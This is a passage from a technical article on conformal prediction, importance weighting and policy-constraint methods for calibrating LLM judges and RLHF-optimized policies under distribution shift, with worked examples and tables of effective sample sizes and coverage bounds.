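| Unweighted | 10% | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 | 30% |
| Classifier weights | 10% | 90.0% | 112 | 1.65 | 29% |
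| Estimated group proportions | 10% | 95.1% | 59 | 1.84 | 31% |
| CS-WCP | 10% | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 | 29% |
| Unweighted | 2% | 97.1% | 31 | 1.88 | 24% |

CS-WCP improves coverage substantially, but it gives a single label on only about 13% of items, compared with 39% for the unweighted method. Its single labels are wrong about as often as the unweighted method's. It achieves higher coverage by abstaining more, and the weights don't seem to help identify the items on which the judge is reliable.

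The unweighted method with a nominal miss rate of 2% did at least as well as CS-WCP on every measure except set size, where the difference is 0.01. But a team couldn't have known beforehand to choose 2%, whereas a rule fixed in advance determines how conservative CS-WCP is. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that stricter versions of simpler methods are competitive.

The large sets are partly justified by poor overlap. If none of the unlabeled old inputs belongs to a group, the group's density ratio has no upper limit. If the calibration set also has few examples from that group, the prediction set for a new input from it contains both labels. This may happen often when one task replaces another.

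In a separate set of 336 transfers, the researchers mixed responses from the same sources in different proportions, so the group model was correct. Unweighted conformal prediction had 44 failures, weighting by the true proportions had 27, and CS-WCP had 13. Running the unweighted method at a miss rate of 7.5% gave 16 failures and the same average set size as CS-WCP.

### Diagnosing a weighting method that fails

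In a companion study, Afrin and Shihab examined how well corrections to judges' stated probabilities transfer between tasks. Their 1,176 transfers covered 13 judges, eight tasks and responses from two language models. The study concerns single probabilities of correctness instead of prediction sets, but it uses the same density ratios. They list four possible reasons why weighting may fail to help:

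- The distribution of labels given the input has changed.
- The old and new inputs don't overlap.
- The model used to estimate the density ratio has the wrong form.
- The samples are too small, or the estimate is too heavily regularized.

They checked their implementation on artificial shifts created from real judge scores. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). For the correction, they used Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds of the judge's probability.

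| Setting | Error without weights | Error with estimated weights | Error with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Conditional shift only | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

The first row shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Under conditional shift, even the true weights don't help. But if weighting doesn't improve the results, that isn't evidence of conditional shift, because weights also made no difference under mild covariate shift, which Platt scaling could handle without them.

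For real changes of task, the classifier usually separated old and new questions perfectly, but the effective sample size was still 23.9 out of 24. This can happen when a classifier gives all the old questions about the same low probability of being new. After rescaling, their weights are nearly equal, so the correction has almost no effect. An effective sample size close to n can therefore mean either that there was no shift or that the weights contain no information about it.

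Afrin and Shihab conclude that the old and new questions don't overlap in their word-frequency representation. This is plausible for tasks as different as math problems and yes/no questions. But the researchers trained the classifier on only 24 old and 16 new texts and did not use cross-fitting, which scores each text with a classifier trained on other texts. With so many word features, a classifier can separate almost any two samples this small if they include texts it was trained on. The fourth cause is therefore hard to rule out.

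#### Sixteen labels from the new task

The same study compared transferred corrections with corrections fitted to 16 labels from the new task. Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides the log-odds by a constant. On the main set of 448 transfers, the judges' raw probabilities had an average error of 0.414.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Change in error | Transfers made worse |
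|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, weighted | old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

New labels helped both corrections, but they helped Platt scaling much more. Temperature scaling has only one number to fit and transferred fairly well without new labels. For four larger judges, Platt scaling fitted on the old task raised the error by 0.018, while fitting it to 16 new labels lowered the error by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge in the study, the old fit raised the error by 0.052 and the new fit lowered it by the same amount.

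Sixteen randomly chosen new examples with human labels are also enough for ordinary conformal prediction at α = 0.1. The threshold is then the largest of the 16 residuals, so the interval may be wide. Average coverage is 16/17, or 94%. True coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points, close to the 6 points for the 99 weighted labels in the example with summaries and code. The guarantee needs no density ratio, and it holds even if raters now judge the same texts differently.

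## Weights for a policy whose probabilities are known

If prompts keep the same distribution and only the policy changes, the probability of the prompt cancels, so a developer can compute the density ratio instead of estimating it. For a response y to a prompt x, it is

w(x, y) = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x),

where π is the optimized policy and π₀ the reference policy. The ratio reflects every change in the responses, including changes that an embedding would omit.

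If raters also judge each text as before, the weighted quantile from the previous section keeps its 90% guarantee however far the policy has moved. But the weights become more unequal as the policy moves further, so the intervals widen and eventually become infinite.

### The weights for best-of-N

For best-of-N, the density ratio depends only on how a response ranks. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that have a lower reward score. A candidate wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates can be the winner, so the density ratio is

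w = N × u^(N−1).

At N = 16, a response that beats 99% of the others has a weight of 13.8, and one that beats half has a weight of 0.0005.

Under the reference policy, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average weight is therefore 1, and the average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1). Dividing the number of labels by the average squared weight gives the effective sample size, so the share of the labels that remains effective is

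(2N − 1)/N².

With 1,000 graded reference responses, the effective sample size is about 121 at N = 16, 31 at N = 64 and 8 at N = 256. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives an equivalent formula as a bound on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared weight minus 1. If many responses tie, the weights are more equal and the effective sample size is larger.

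At α = 0.1, an interval is infinite when the new response's weight exceeds one-ninth of the total calibration weight, or about 111 for 1,000 examples. A best-of-N weight is at most N, so infinite intervals appear once N passes about 111. Winners' weights are spread almost evenly between 0 and N, because u^N is uniformly distributed for winners. At N = 256, about 57% of winners (1 − 111/256) therefore get infinite intervals. These winners rank highest for their prompts, where the reward model's errors matter most.

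The team also has to estimate u by sampling and scoring more reference responses to each prompt. This needs no human labels, but the weight is sensitive to small errors in u. At N = 64, the weight is 64 when u = 1 and 34 when u = 0.99, so a hundred samples per prompt are too few.

A simpler method avoids estimating u. For each graded response, the team generates N − 1 others and keeps the graded one only if it scores highest. The remaining responses are exact draws from best-of-N, so ordinary conformal prediction applies. This keeps about one response in N, or 62 of 1,000 at N = 16. That is about half the effective sample size that weighting gives.

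When N is large, grading winners directly requires far fewer grades than weighting graded reference responses. At N = 256, nine graded winners are enough to give every new winner a finite interval, while weighting 1,000 graded reference responses gives an infinite interval more than half the time. Weighting makes sense mainly when the reference responses are already graded and N is small, or when a team wants to compare several values of N without collecting new grades for each.

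### The weights for the KL-regularized optimum

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and a constant. Suppose the reference policy's scores for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let z be a response's distance from the average score in standard deviations, and let t = σ/β. Then:

- The density ratio is exp(tz − t²/2).
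- Under the optimized policy, z is normal with mean t and standard deviation 1.
- The KL divergence is t²/2.
- The average squared weight under the reference policy is exp(t²).

The effective fraction is therefore exp(−t²), or

exp(−2 × KL).

The effective sample size is 13.5% of the number of labels on reference responses at a KL divergence of 1 nat, and under 0.005% at 5 nats. At 5 nats, it takes about 22,000 labels on reference responses to match one label on the optimized policy's own responses.

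The table compares the two kinds of policy. Its last column assumes that the 1,000 calibration weights add up to their expected total of 1,000.

| Optimized policy | KL divergence | Effective fraction | Effective sample size from 1,000 labels | Infinite intervals at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 nats | 12.1% | 121 | none |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 nats | 3.1% | 31 | none |
| Best-of-256 | 4.5 nats | 0.8% | 8 | 57% |
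| KL-regularized, normal scores | 1 nat | 13.5% | 135 | 0.4% |
| KL-regularized, normal scores | 2 nats | 1.8% | 18 | 9% |
| KL-regularized, normal scores | 3 nats | 0.2% | 2 | 24% |
| KL-regularized, normal scores | 5 nats | under 0.005% | less than 1 | 54% |

At the same KL divergence, best-of-N wastes far fewer labels than the KL-regularized policy because its weights can't exceed N, while the KL-regularized policy's weights have no upper limit when scores are normal. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that when no two responses tie, the two policies coincide only if the reward has a maximum and its distribution falls off exponentially below it. Determining how many labels remain effective therefore requires some knowledge of how the scores are distributed, as well as the KL divergence.

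In the Gaussian example of optimization, the interval S ± 1.645 covered only 36% of responses at a divergence of 4 nats. Weighting would restore the 90% guarantee, but the effective sample size would be only exp(−8), or 0.03%, of the number of labels. With a thousand labels, the intervals would mostly be infinite or depend on a few extreme examples.

### How many samples reweighting needs

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from weighted draws from another. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under fairly general conditions, this takes about exp(KL) draws. At a KL of 5 nats, that is about 148 draws, which seems to contradict the figure of 22,000 above.

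The two figures measure different things. The 22,000 is based on the variance of the weights, which a few very large values can dominate even when the estimate is usually close. Chatterjee and Diaconis instead ask when the estimate is close with high probability, and they show that a sample size based on the variance can be far larger than necessary.

Their figure of exp(KL) draws is also approximate. The required number can differ from it by a factor that depends on how much the log density ratio varies under the new distribution. For normal scores at 5 nats, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.2, so one standard deviation either way gives a range of 6 to 3,500 draws. For best-of-256, the log ratio varies much less, and exp(KL) is about 94, close to the 128 calculated from the variance.

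Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replace this range with an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. As the problem and the number of draws n change together, the estimate converges to the right value if and only if the density ratio of a draw from the new distribution becomes negligible compared with n. Weighted conformal prediction similarly compares each response's density ratio with n, and the interval is infinite when the ratio exceeds about n/9.

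With too few draws, the weights also tend to add up to less than n. At 5 nats, the optimized policy's typical response scores 3.2 standard deviations above the reference average, and only about one reference response in 1,300 scores that high. Almost half of all calibration sets of 1,000 contain no such response. Those sets have a low total weight, which lowers the limit for an infinite interval. The true share of infinite intervals at 5 nats is therefore higher than the table's 54%.

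The same problem makes the effective sample size unreliable when it is computed from observed weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging accuracy by the sample variance, which the effective sample size depends on. If a calibration set misses the responses with the largest ratios, its weights look more equal than they should.

### How far policies move in RLHF

Descriptions of RLHF runs often give the penalty β, which only limits how far a policy can move. A policy that does better than the reference on the penalized objective must gain more reward than it pays in penalty, so its KL divergence is less than

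(gain in average reward)/β.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.005 in their main runs and measured rewards in standard deviations. This penalty allows a divergence of up to 200 nats for each standard deviation of reward gained. Their strictest setting, β = 0.05, allows up to 20 nats. Policies may stay well below these limits, but penalties of this size don't guarantee that they stay within the range where reweighting works.

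Some papers report KL divergence per token, which can make a large change look small because the divergence for a whole response is the sum over its tokens. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), for example, plots safety and helpfulness against the per-token divergence during fine-tuning after RLHF, and finds that both fall as the divergence grows. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens during training. At a hypothetical 0.01 nats per token, a 218-token response would have a divergence of 2.2 nats and an 847-token response 8.5 nats. Under the normal model, the effective fraction would fall from about 1.3% to 1 in 23 million.

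The divergence also depends on the stage and type of training. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) finds that in well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, the divergence grows at first, then more slowly. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a policy without a penalty on a deliberately cautious reward model and reports that it performs well despite a large divergence. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty for long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, because models trained on them can move far from where they started. A good policy may therefore be too far from the reference for reweighting.

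### Causal Judge Evaluation

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested exact-ratio weighting on real responses. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, then tried to estimate the average quality of other policies by reweighting these answers. GPT-5 grades served as the true quality, so the experiment doesn't measure agreement with people.

| Policy to evaluate | Effective fraction of the original answers |
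|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, different random seed | 26% |
| Same model, modified system prompt | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% |
| Deliberately unhelpful policy | 0.4% |

Changing only the system prompt reduced the effective sample size from 4,961 answers to about 30. The weighted estimates put 38% of policy pairs in the right order, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Generating new answers and grading them with a cheap judge, calibrated on a sample of GPT-5 grades, ordered 94% correctly. The weighted estimates' nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true averages 98% of the time but were too wide to rank the policies.

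The first row of the table compares two copies of the same policy, so the density ratio should be exactly 1 for every response and the effective fraction should be 100%, not 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suggest that inconsistent tokenization, nondeterministic model servers and rounding errors corrupted the probabilities. If the error in the logarithm of the ratio were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.2 would be enough to reduce the effective fraction to 26%. For a response of 500 tokens, independent errors of about 0.05 per token would add up to this. A developer who runs both models on the same software may get better results, but the computed ratio can still be noisy.

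The probabilities must also account for the sampling settings. If the reference policy generated the calibration responses with a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, any response containing an excluded token violates overlap.

#### Why more equal weights didn't help

Landesberg and Narayan also smoothed the weights by making them depend on the judge's score. This raised the effective fraction to between 82% and 95% for the three changed policies, but the estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly. They attributed the failure to poor overlap, because only 19% to 49% of the original answers fell inside the region containing the 90% of responses most typical of the new policy.

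The paper reports that poor overlap inflates standard errors 24- to 61-fold, and these shares alone explain little of that. In its lower bound on the standard error, the factor for missing the region is 0.9 divided by the square root of the share inside it. That factor is only between 1.3 and 2.1 here, so most of the inflation must come from unequal weights within the region.

The smoothed weights probably failed simply because smoothing removed most of the information about how the policies differ, along with the noise. At an effective fraction of 95%, the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.23 around their mean of 1, so a weighted average of the rewards can differ from the unweighted one by at most 0.23 of the rewards' standard deviation. Whatever the true quality of the policy with the modified prompt, its estimate had to stay close to the original policy's average.

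The ranking results concern averages over thousands of prompts and don't measure the coverage of individual intervals. The effective fractions are more relevant to conformal prediction because the weighted quantile uses the same density ratios. With weights this unequal, weighted conformal prediction with correct ratios would return wide intervals, much like the confidence intervals in this experiment.

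### Conformal off-policy prediction

The intervals so far apply to a particular response. A developer may instead want to know, before generating anything, what grade a new policy's response to a prompt is likely to get. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) constructs intervals for this grade from data collected under an old policy. In the paper's setting, a policy is given a context (for a language model, the prompt), takes one action (the response) and receives one outcome (the grade).

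Because the interval depends only on the prompt, changing the policy changes the distribution of the grade given the input. The method therefore weights each calibration example by how much more likely its grade is under the new policy:

w(x, grade) = P(grade | x, new policy) / P(grade | x, old policy).

This equals the density ratio averaged over the old policy's responses to x that received that grade. Averaging makes the weights more equal. In the earlier medical example, the share of answers with a citation rose from 50% to 90%. The density ratios for individual answers are 1.8 with a citation and 0.2 without, which gives an effective fraction of 61%. Approval rises from 60% to 76%, so the verdict-based weights are 1.27 for approval and 0.6 for disapproval, which raises the effective fraction to 90%.

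The drawback is that the team now needs to know how likely each response is to get each grade, as well as the policies' probabilities. Taufiq and colleagues fit a model of the grade, sample responses from both policies, and average the model's predicted probabilities to estimate the weights. They then test each possible grade separately, because the weights depend on the grade being tested.

With exact weights, the interval has at least 90% marginal coverage. If the weights are estimated, the guaranteed coverage falls by half their average absolute error, as under covariate shift.

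In a toy experiment with a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 85% of outcomes at the largest change in policy. The weighted method covered 91% with estimated weights and 90% with exact ones. With estimated weights, its intervals were about 11% wider than the ordinary ones. A standard importance-sampling method covered 94%, but its intervals were more than four times as wide. Intervals taken directly from the fitted outcome model covered 87%, which supports the researchers' view that using the model only for weights makes coverage less sensitive to the model's errors.

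Errors in the outcome model are a greater concern under RLHF. If the outcome model shares the reward model's errors, it will predict high grades for the responses that the optimized policy has learned to overproduce. The weights then favor high grades too strongly, and the whole interval can lie above the true grade. More samples from the two policies reduce random error in the weights but can't correct this bias.

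Weights have higher variance for multi-turn conversations than for single responses, because the density ratio of a whole conversation is the product of the ratios for its turns. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, call this growth in variance the curse of horizon. They avoid full-length weights by combining a few observed rewards with a learned prediction of the rest, so their coverage guarantee depends partly on that prediction.

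### Feedback covariate shift

The calculations so far assume that the calibration labels did not influence the new policy. If a team also uses those labels to train the reward model or choose a checkpoint, the new responses depend on the calibration data, a problem called feedback covariate shift. Computing π(y|x) exactly doesn't remove this dependence.

The weights express how likely each example is to be the new one. If example i had been the new one, the team would have trained on the others, including the example that is actually new. The policy would then have been slightly different. The weight of example i should therefore be

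π₋ᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ is the policy that training would have produced after this exchange. Clara Fannjiang and colleagues introduced weights of this kind in their 2022 paper on biomolecular design. They restore the finite-sample guarantee for a single round of training and optimization.

The exact method takes a lot of computation because it has to train the hypothetical policies. Each calibration example requires its own π₋ᵢ, and each possible grade of the new response changes the data on which those policies train. With 1,000 calibration examples and five possible grades, the method takes 5,000 training runs for each new response. This can be practical for linear regression, where a formula updates the fit after one example changes. It is infeasible for a large language model, and random variation between training runs would add to the computation.

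RLHF often runs for several rounds, with new labels on each round's responses. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) credit a 2024 paper by Prinster and others with extending the guarantee to this case, and in principle to any data distribution. The weights must then account for the different orders in which the examples could have arrived, because each order could have led to a different sequence of policies. Ten examples have 3.6 million possible orders, and although many lead to the same policies when a whole batch comes from one round, an exact calculation would still require far too much retraining.

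Feedback weights can be practical to compute if the labels only help choose among a few finished checkpoints. The team can repeat the choice for each exchange of examples and each possible grade without any training, because it needs only each checkpoint's probabilities for the responses. If no exchange changes the choice, the weights equal the ordinary ones. If the choice is close, some exchanges change it, and the examples involved get their weights from a different checkpoint.

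This requires a selection rule that is fixed in advance and uses only the data. Prinster and colleagues point out that these methods give valid sets for a given policy, but that using the sets to select the policy removes the guarantee. The intervals and the policy would then depend on each other, as in UARM.

For a large model, the practical way to avoid feedback covariate shift is to keep the calibration labels out of every training and selection decision. Labels collected on the final policy's responses meet this condition automatically and need no density ratios.

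## Guarantees from limiting how far the policy moves

Before training finishes, a developer has no responses from the final policy to label and can't compute its density ratios. The developer can still limit how far training may move the policy and calibrate for the worst policy within that limit. This requires labels only for the reference policy's responses. The guarantee holds only if the distribution of prompts stays the same and raters judge each text as they did during calibration.

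### A cap on the density ratio

Suppose no response is more than B times as likely under the optimized policy as under the reference policy. Misses, taken together, are then at most B times as frequent as before. An interval with miss rate α on reference responses has a miss rate of at most

B × α

on the optimized policy's responses, whatever errors the reward model makes.

The density ratio for best-of-N, N × u^(N−1), never exceeds N, so the miss rate can rise by at most a factor of N. To keep the miss rate for best-of-16 at or below 10%, a team can calibrate at α = 0.1/16 = 0.00625. This takes at least 159 calibration labels, since even a threshold set at the largest of n residuals only guarantees a miss rate of at most 1/(n+1). Best-of-64 takes at least 639 labels and best-of-256 at least 2,559. Unlike weighting, this method doesn't require the team to estimate u for each response.

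The intervals are usually wider than necessary. In the Gaussian example, calibrating at 0.00625 gives about S ± 2.7, which covers 97% of best-of-16 winners, although S ± 2.3 would be enough to cover 90%. The bound is close to exact only if the responses the intervals miss are the ones that rank highest for their prompts.

A KL-penalized policy's density ratio to the reference policy is capped only if the scores have a maximum. If no response to a prompt scores more than d points above the reference policy's average, the ratio is at most exp(d/β). With d = 2 and β = 0.5, the cap is about 55 and calibration requires at least 545 labels. With β = 0.1, it requires almost 5 billion labels.

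### The worst case under a KL budget

Developers are more likely to know the KL divergence than the largest density ratio. Because KL divergence is an average, a small value still allows a few responses to become vastly more likely.

To find the worst case, sort responses into hits, whose intervals contain the grade, and misses. Merging outcomes in this way can't increase the KL divergence. If coverage is c under the reference policy and c′ under the optimized one, then

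c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ KL.

The left side is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with hit probabilities c′ and c. The guaranteed coverage is the smallest c′ that satisfies the inequality. For example, with c = 0.9 and c′ = 0.31, the left side is −0.33 + 1.33 = 1.00, so a budget of 1 nat allows coverage to fall to 31%. With the same c and c′ = 0, the left side is ln 10, or about 2.3, so a budget of at least ln 10 nats allows every response to be a miss.

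Solving the same formula for c with c′ = 0.9 gives the stricter level at which a team would have to calibrate.

| KL budget | Lowest possible coverage of a 90% interval | Fewest labels that restore 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nat | 74% | 60 |
| 0.5 nat | 50% | about 3,800 |
| 1 nat | 31% | about 570,000 |
| 2 nats | 5% | about 13 billion |

The required number of labels grows so fast because a policy can make rare responses much more common without moving far from the reference policy. With 1 nat, a kind of response that the reference policy writes once in 570,000 times can make up 10% of the policy's responses. Each further 0.1 nat multiplies the required number of labels by about 2.7.

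The worst-case policy at 1 nat makes every miss 6.9 times as likely and every hit about a third as likely. An optimizer that uses only the score usually can't separate hits from misses that well. In the Gaussian example, the KL-penalized policy still had 74% coverage at 1 nat. When errors are rare and large, coverage falls closer to the worst case, because a very high score then identifies a miss.

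#### Other measures of distance

Other measures of distance lead to very different requirements for the same policy. As with conditional shift, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance (*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2025). For the chi-squared divergence, it falls by at most √(χ² × c(1 − c)). The next table applies each measure to best-of-16.

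| What the team knows about best-of-16 | Value | Fewest labels for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 16 | 159 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.3 | 744 |
| KL divergence | 1.8 nats | about 2.4 billion |
| Total variation distance | 0.78 | no number is enough |

With a total variation distance of 0.78, up to 78% of the new responses could be ones the reference policy never writes, and calibration on reference responses cannot account for them. A team that wants a guarantee of this kind should therefore limit the density ratio directly, which the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF does not do.

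### Robust conformal prediction

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, built a general method on this two-outcome calculation. The user picks a measure of divergence and a radius, which is the largest shift to prepare for. The method computes the stricter coverage level from α and these two choices, without using the data, and then takes the ordinary quantile of the calibration scores at that level. It therefore amounts to ordinary conformal prediction with a smaller α. If the true shift exceeds the radius, the theorem still guarantees a lower, computable level of coverage.

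With too few labels, the basic version of the method uses the largest calibration residual instead of returning an infinite interval. With 1,000 labels and a radius of 1 nat, the theorem then guarantees only 78% coverage, below the 90% target. A simpler corollary subtracts a constant divided by n + 1 from the target. Here the constant is about 5,100, so the corollary guarantees nothing with 1,000 labels.

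The experiments tested much milder shifts than policy optimization produces. Some used new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had built by repeating the original collection procedures. On these sets, ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of labels instead of 95%, and 80% instead of 90%. The robust method covered more in every case, and Cauchois and colleagues report that its prediction sets were not substantially larger. In tests on nine tabular datasets, they used a chi-squared radius of 0.01, which is hundreds of times smaller than the divergence for best-of-16.

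They also propose a method for choosing the radius. It searches the calibration data for regions where nonconformity scores are high, then sets the radius so that the intervals keep their coverage there. They describe the method as heuristic. For a reward model, one obvious region to check is the top sixteenth of its scores. However, the search can't find flaws that are absent from the calibration responses, and optimization may make those flaws common.

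*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) objects that the method guards against the worst-case joint change in inputs and labels without distinguishing covariate shift from conditional shift. This matters especially in RLHF, where a developer can compute the change in responses but not any change in how raters judge them. It would make sense to use the known ratios for the responses and the worst-case bound only for changes in the raters' judgments.

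### Coverage over a chosen family of shifts

Guaranteeing coverage for every policy within a given distance requires larger prediction sets, while weighting guarantees coverage for only one policy. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides an intermediate guarantee, which holds for every density ratio in a family that the user chooses.

The user specifies d functions of the input, and the family consists of all weighted sums of these functions that are never negative. The method uses quantile regression to fit the threshold for the nonconformity score, also as a weighted sum of these functions. For each candidate label, it adds the new example with that label to the regression and includes the label in the set if its score is at or below the fitted threshold. Because the regression treats the new example the same way as the calibration examples,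 coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size for every ratio in the family.

If the only function is a constant, the method reduces to split conformal prediction. With one function per group, equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside, it guarantees coverage in each group. Unlike separate thresholds for each group, it can handle groups that overlap, as coding prompts and long answers do.

#### Shifts toward high reward

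Best-of-N fits into such a family because its density ratio depends only on u. A team that wants one method for N = 1, 4, 16 and 64 can use the functions 1, u³, u¹⁵ and u⁶³. Coverage is then at least 90% for each N and for any policy that switches among them at random. If the scores are continuous, coverage exceeds the target by at most d/(n+1) times the average of the largest ratio in the sample. With 1,000 labels, coverage for best-of-16 is between 90% and about 96%. For best-of-64, the upper bound is uninformative because it is above 100%.

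Using a family of ratios can't make up for a shortage of high-scoring responses in the calibration set. The fitting conditions imply that the prediction set is unbounded whenever weighted conformal prediction would return an infinite interval for any ratio in the family. If the team adds best-of-256 to the family above, at least 57% of best-of-256 winners get unbounded prediction sets. At least 5% of best-of-16 winners do too, because adding the stronger shift affects the prediction set of every response near the top of the ranking.

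Reinforcement learning is harder to handle. Once training is over, a developer can compute the policy's density ratio and add it to the family. Before then, the family can contain only guesses, such as functions of the score, the length or the topic. If the policy learns an odd format that the reward model overrates, and no function in the family tracks that format, the guarantee doesn't apply. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) criticizes the method more generally for requiring precise knowledge of the expected shifts, and notes that its prediction sets may be too large to be useful.

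Including every conceivable function doesn't work either, because with as many functions as examples, the regression can fit all the scores exactly, and the method then returns every label. Gibbs and colleagues handle very rich families by penalizing complicated thresholds. Coverage may then fall below 90%, but they show how to estimate it for each shift in the family. In a simulation, their estimates matched the measured coverage. A developer could use such estimates to check a planned shift toward high scores before deploying the policy.

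*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to density ratios that depend on the label as well as the input. A team could then prepare for stricter raters by including a shift in which low grades become twice as common for long answers. The guarantee still holds only if the family of shifts contains the one that occurs.

### Conformal Policy Control

The methods so far take a given limit on how far the policy may move and widen the intervals to match. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster et al., ICML 2026) starts from a tolerable failure rate and uses calibration data to set that limit. The procedure has six steps.

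1. Run a safe policy, meaning one whose average loss is already at or below the tolerance α. Record a loss between 0 and 1 for each response, such as 1 if a rater finds a false claim and 0 otherwise.
2. Train an optimized policy by any method on part of the data, and keep the rest for calibration.
3. For each candidate cap B, define a constrained policy that gives each response a probability proportional to the smaller of π(y|x) and B × π₀(y|x), where π is the optimized policy and π₀ the safe one.
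4. Estimate the constrained policy's average loss by weighting the calibration losses by its density ratios. Include one imaginary response with the largest possible weight and a loss of 1.
5. Raise the cap from its smallest value until this estimate exceeds α, and keep the last cap that passed.
6. At deployment, sample from the constrained policy.

With a small enough cap, the constrained policy is identical to the safe one. With a large enough cap, it is the optimized policy.

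Step 6 uses rejection sampling because summing the probabilities of all possible responses is infeasible. The system draws a response from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability min(1, B × π₀(y|x)/π(y|x)), and repeats until it accepts one. The accepted responses follow the constrained policy exactly. Drawing from the safe policy also works, with a different acceptance probability, and is more efficient when the cap is small.

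#### A worked example

Suppose a medical assistant's safe policy gives general answers 90% of the time and specific ones 10% of the time. The optimized policy reverses these shares. Raters find a false claim in 5% of general answers and 30% of specific ones, so the failure rate is 7.5% for the safe policy and 27.5% for the optimized one. The developer tolerates a failure rate of up to 15%.

With perfect knowledge, the developer could allow 40% specific answers. Suppose instead that the calibration set has 180 general answers with 9 failures and 20 specific answers with 6. At a 40% share, each specific answer has a weight of 4 and each general answer a weight of 0.67. Including the imaginary failure, the estimated loss is

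(6 × 4 + 9 × 0.67 + 4)/(200 + 4) = 16.7%,

which is too high. The search stops at a cap of about 0.52, where 34% of answers are specific and the true failure rate is 13.6%. Rejection sampling then accepts about 15% of draws from the optimized policy, or 29% of draws from the safe one.

A cap can be below 1 because it applies before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. After rescaling, specific answers are 3.4 times as likely as under the safe policy. The rescaling constant can differ from prompt to prompt, but the published pseudocode estimates a single constant for each cap. A developer with varied prompts would need a separate estimate for each prompt.

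#### Why the search starts from the safe policy

The average loss doesn't always rise with the cap. A policy may become worse and then better as it moves toward the optimized one, and estimates at different caps also fluctuate by chance. A search that moves downward from the optimized policy and stops at the first acceptable estimate could choose a cap that only looks safe by chance. An upward search accepts a cap only if every smaller cap on the grid also passes.

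This order also helps with the proof. As in conformal risk control, the search uses the worst possible loss for the new response, so it never returns a larger cap than it would with the actual loss.

That comparison alone doesn't prove that the loss stays within α, because the chosen cap, like SCOPE's threshold, depends on which examples are in the calibration set. Prinster and colleagues show that this dependence can push the loss above α, using a counterexample for the version of their method that tunes a threshold instead of a policy. It has three examples, and whichever one is left out as the new example, the search picks a setting at which that example's loss is 1.5 times α.

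Their theorem therefore includes a term for stability. With losses between 0 and 1, the average loss under the deployed policy is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε.

Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when the new example is swapped with a calibration example. At α = 0.1, an ε of 5% raises the bound to 14.5%. The policy must also change smoothly with the cap. The construction ensures this, because a 1% change in the cap changes the probability of any response by at most about 1%.

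The theorem assumes exact weights. Computing them over several rounds of training requires the same impractical sum over orderings as under feedback covariate shift. The implementation treats all past data as draws from a mixture of the earlier policies and estimates the largest possible weight from a sample. The finite-sample guarantee doesn't cover these approximations.

#### Protection against rare flaws

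The imaginary failure in step 4 limits the policy even when the calibration set contains no failures. At α = 0.1 and with 1,000 labels, the imaginary failure's weight can't exceed about 111, the limit for a finite interval in weighted conformal prediction. If the safe policy shows some flaw once in 10,000 responses, the calibration set will probably contain no example of it. Even so, the constrained policy can show that flaw in at most about 1.1% of its responses, however high the reward model scores it. A KL budget of 1 nat gives no comparable protection.

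#### Three experiments

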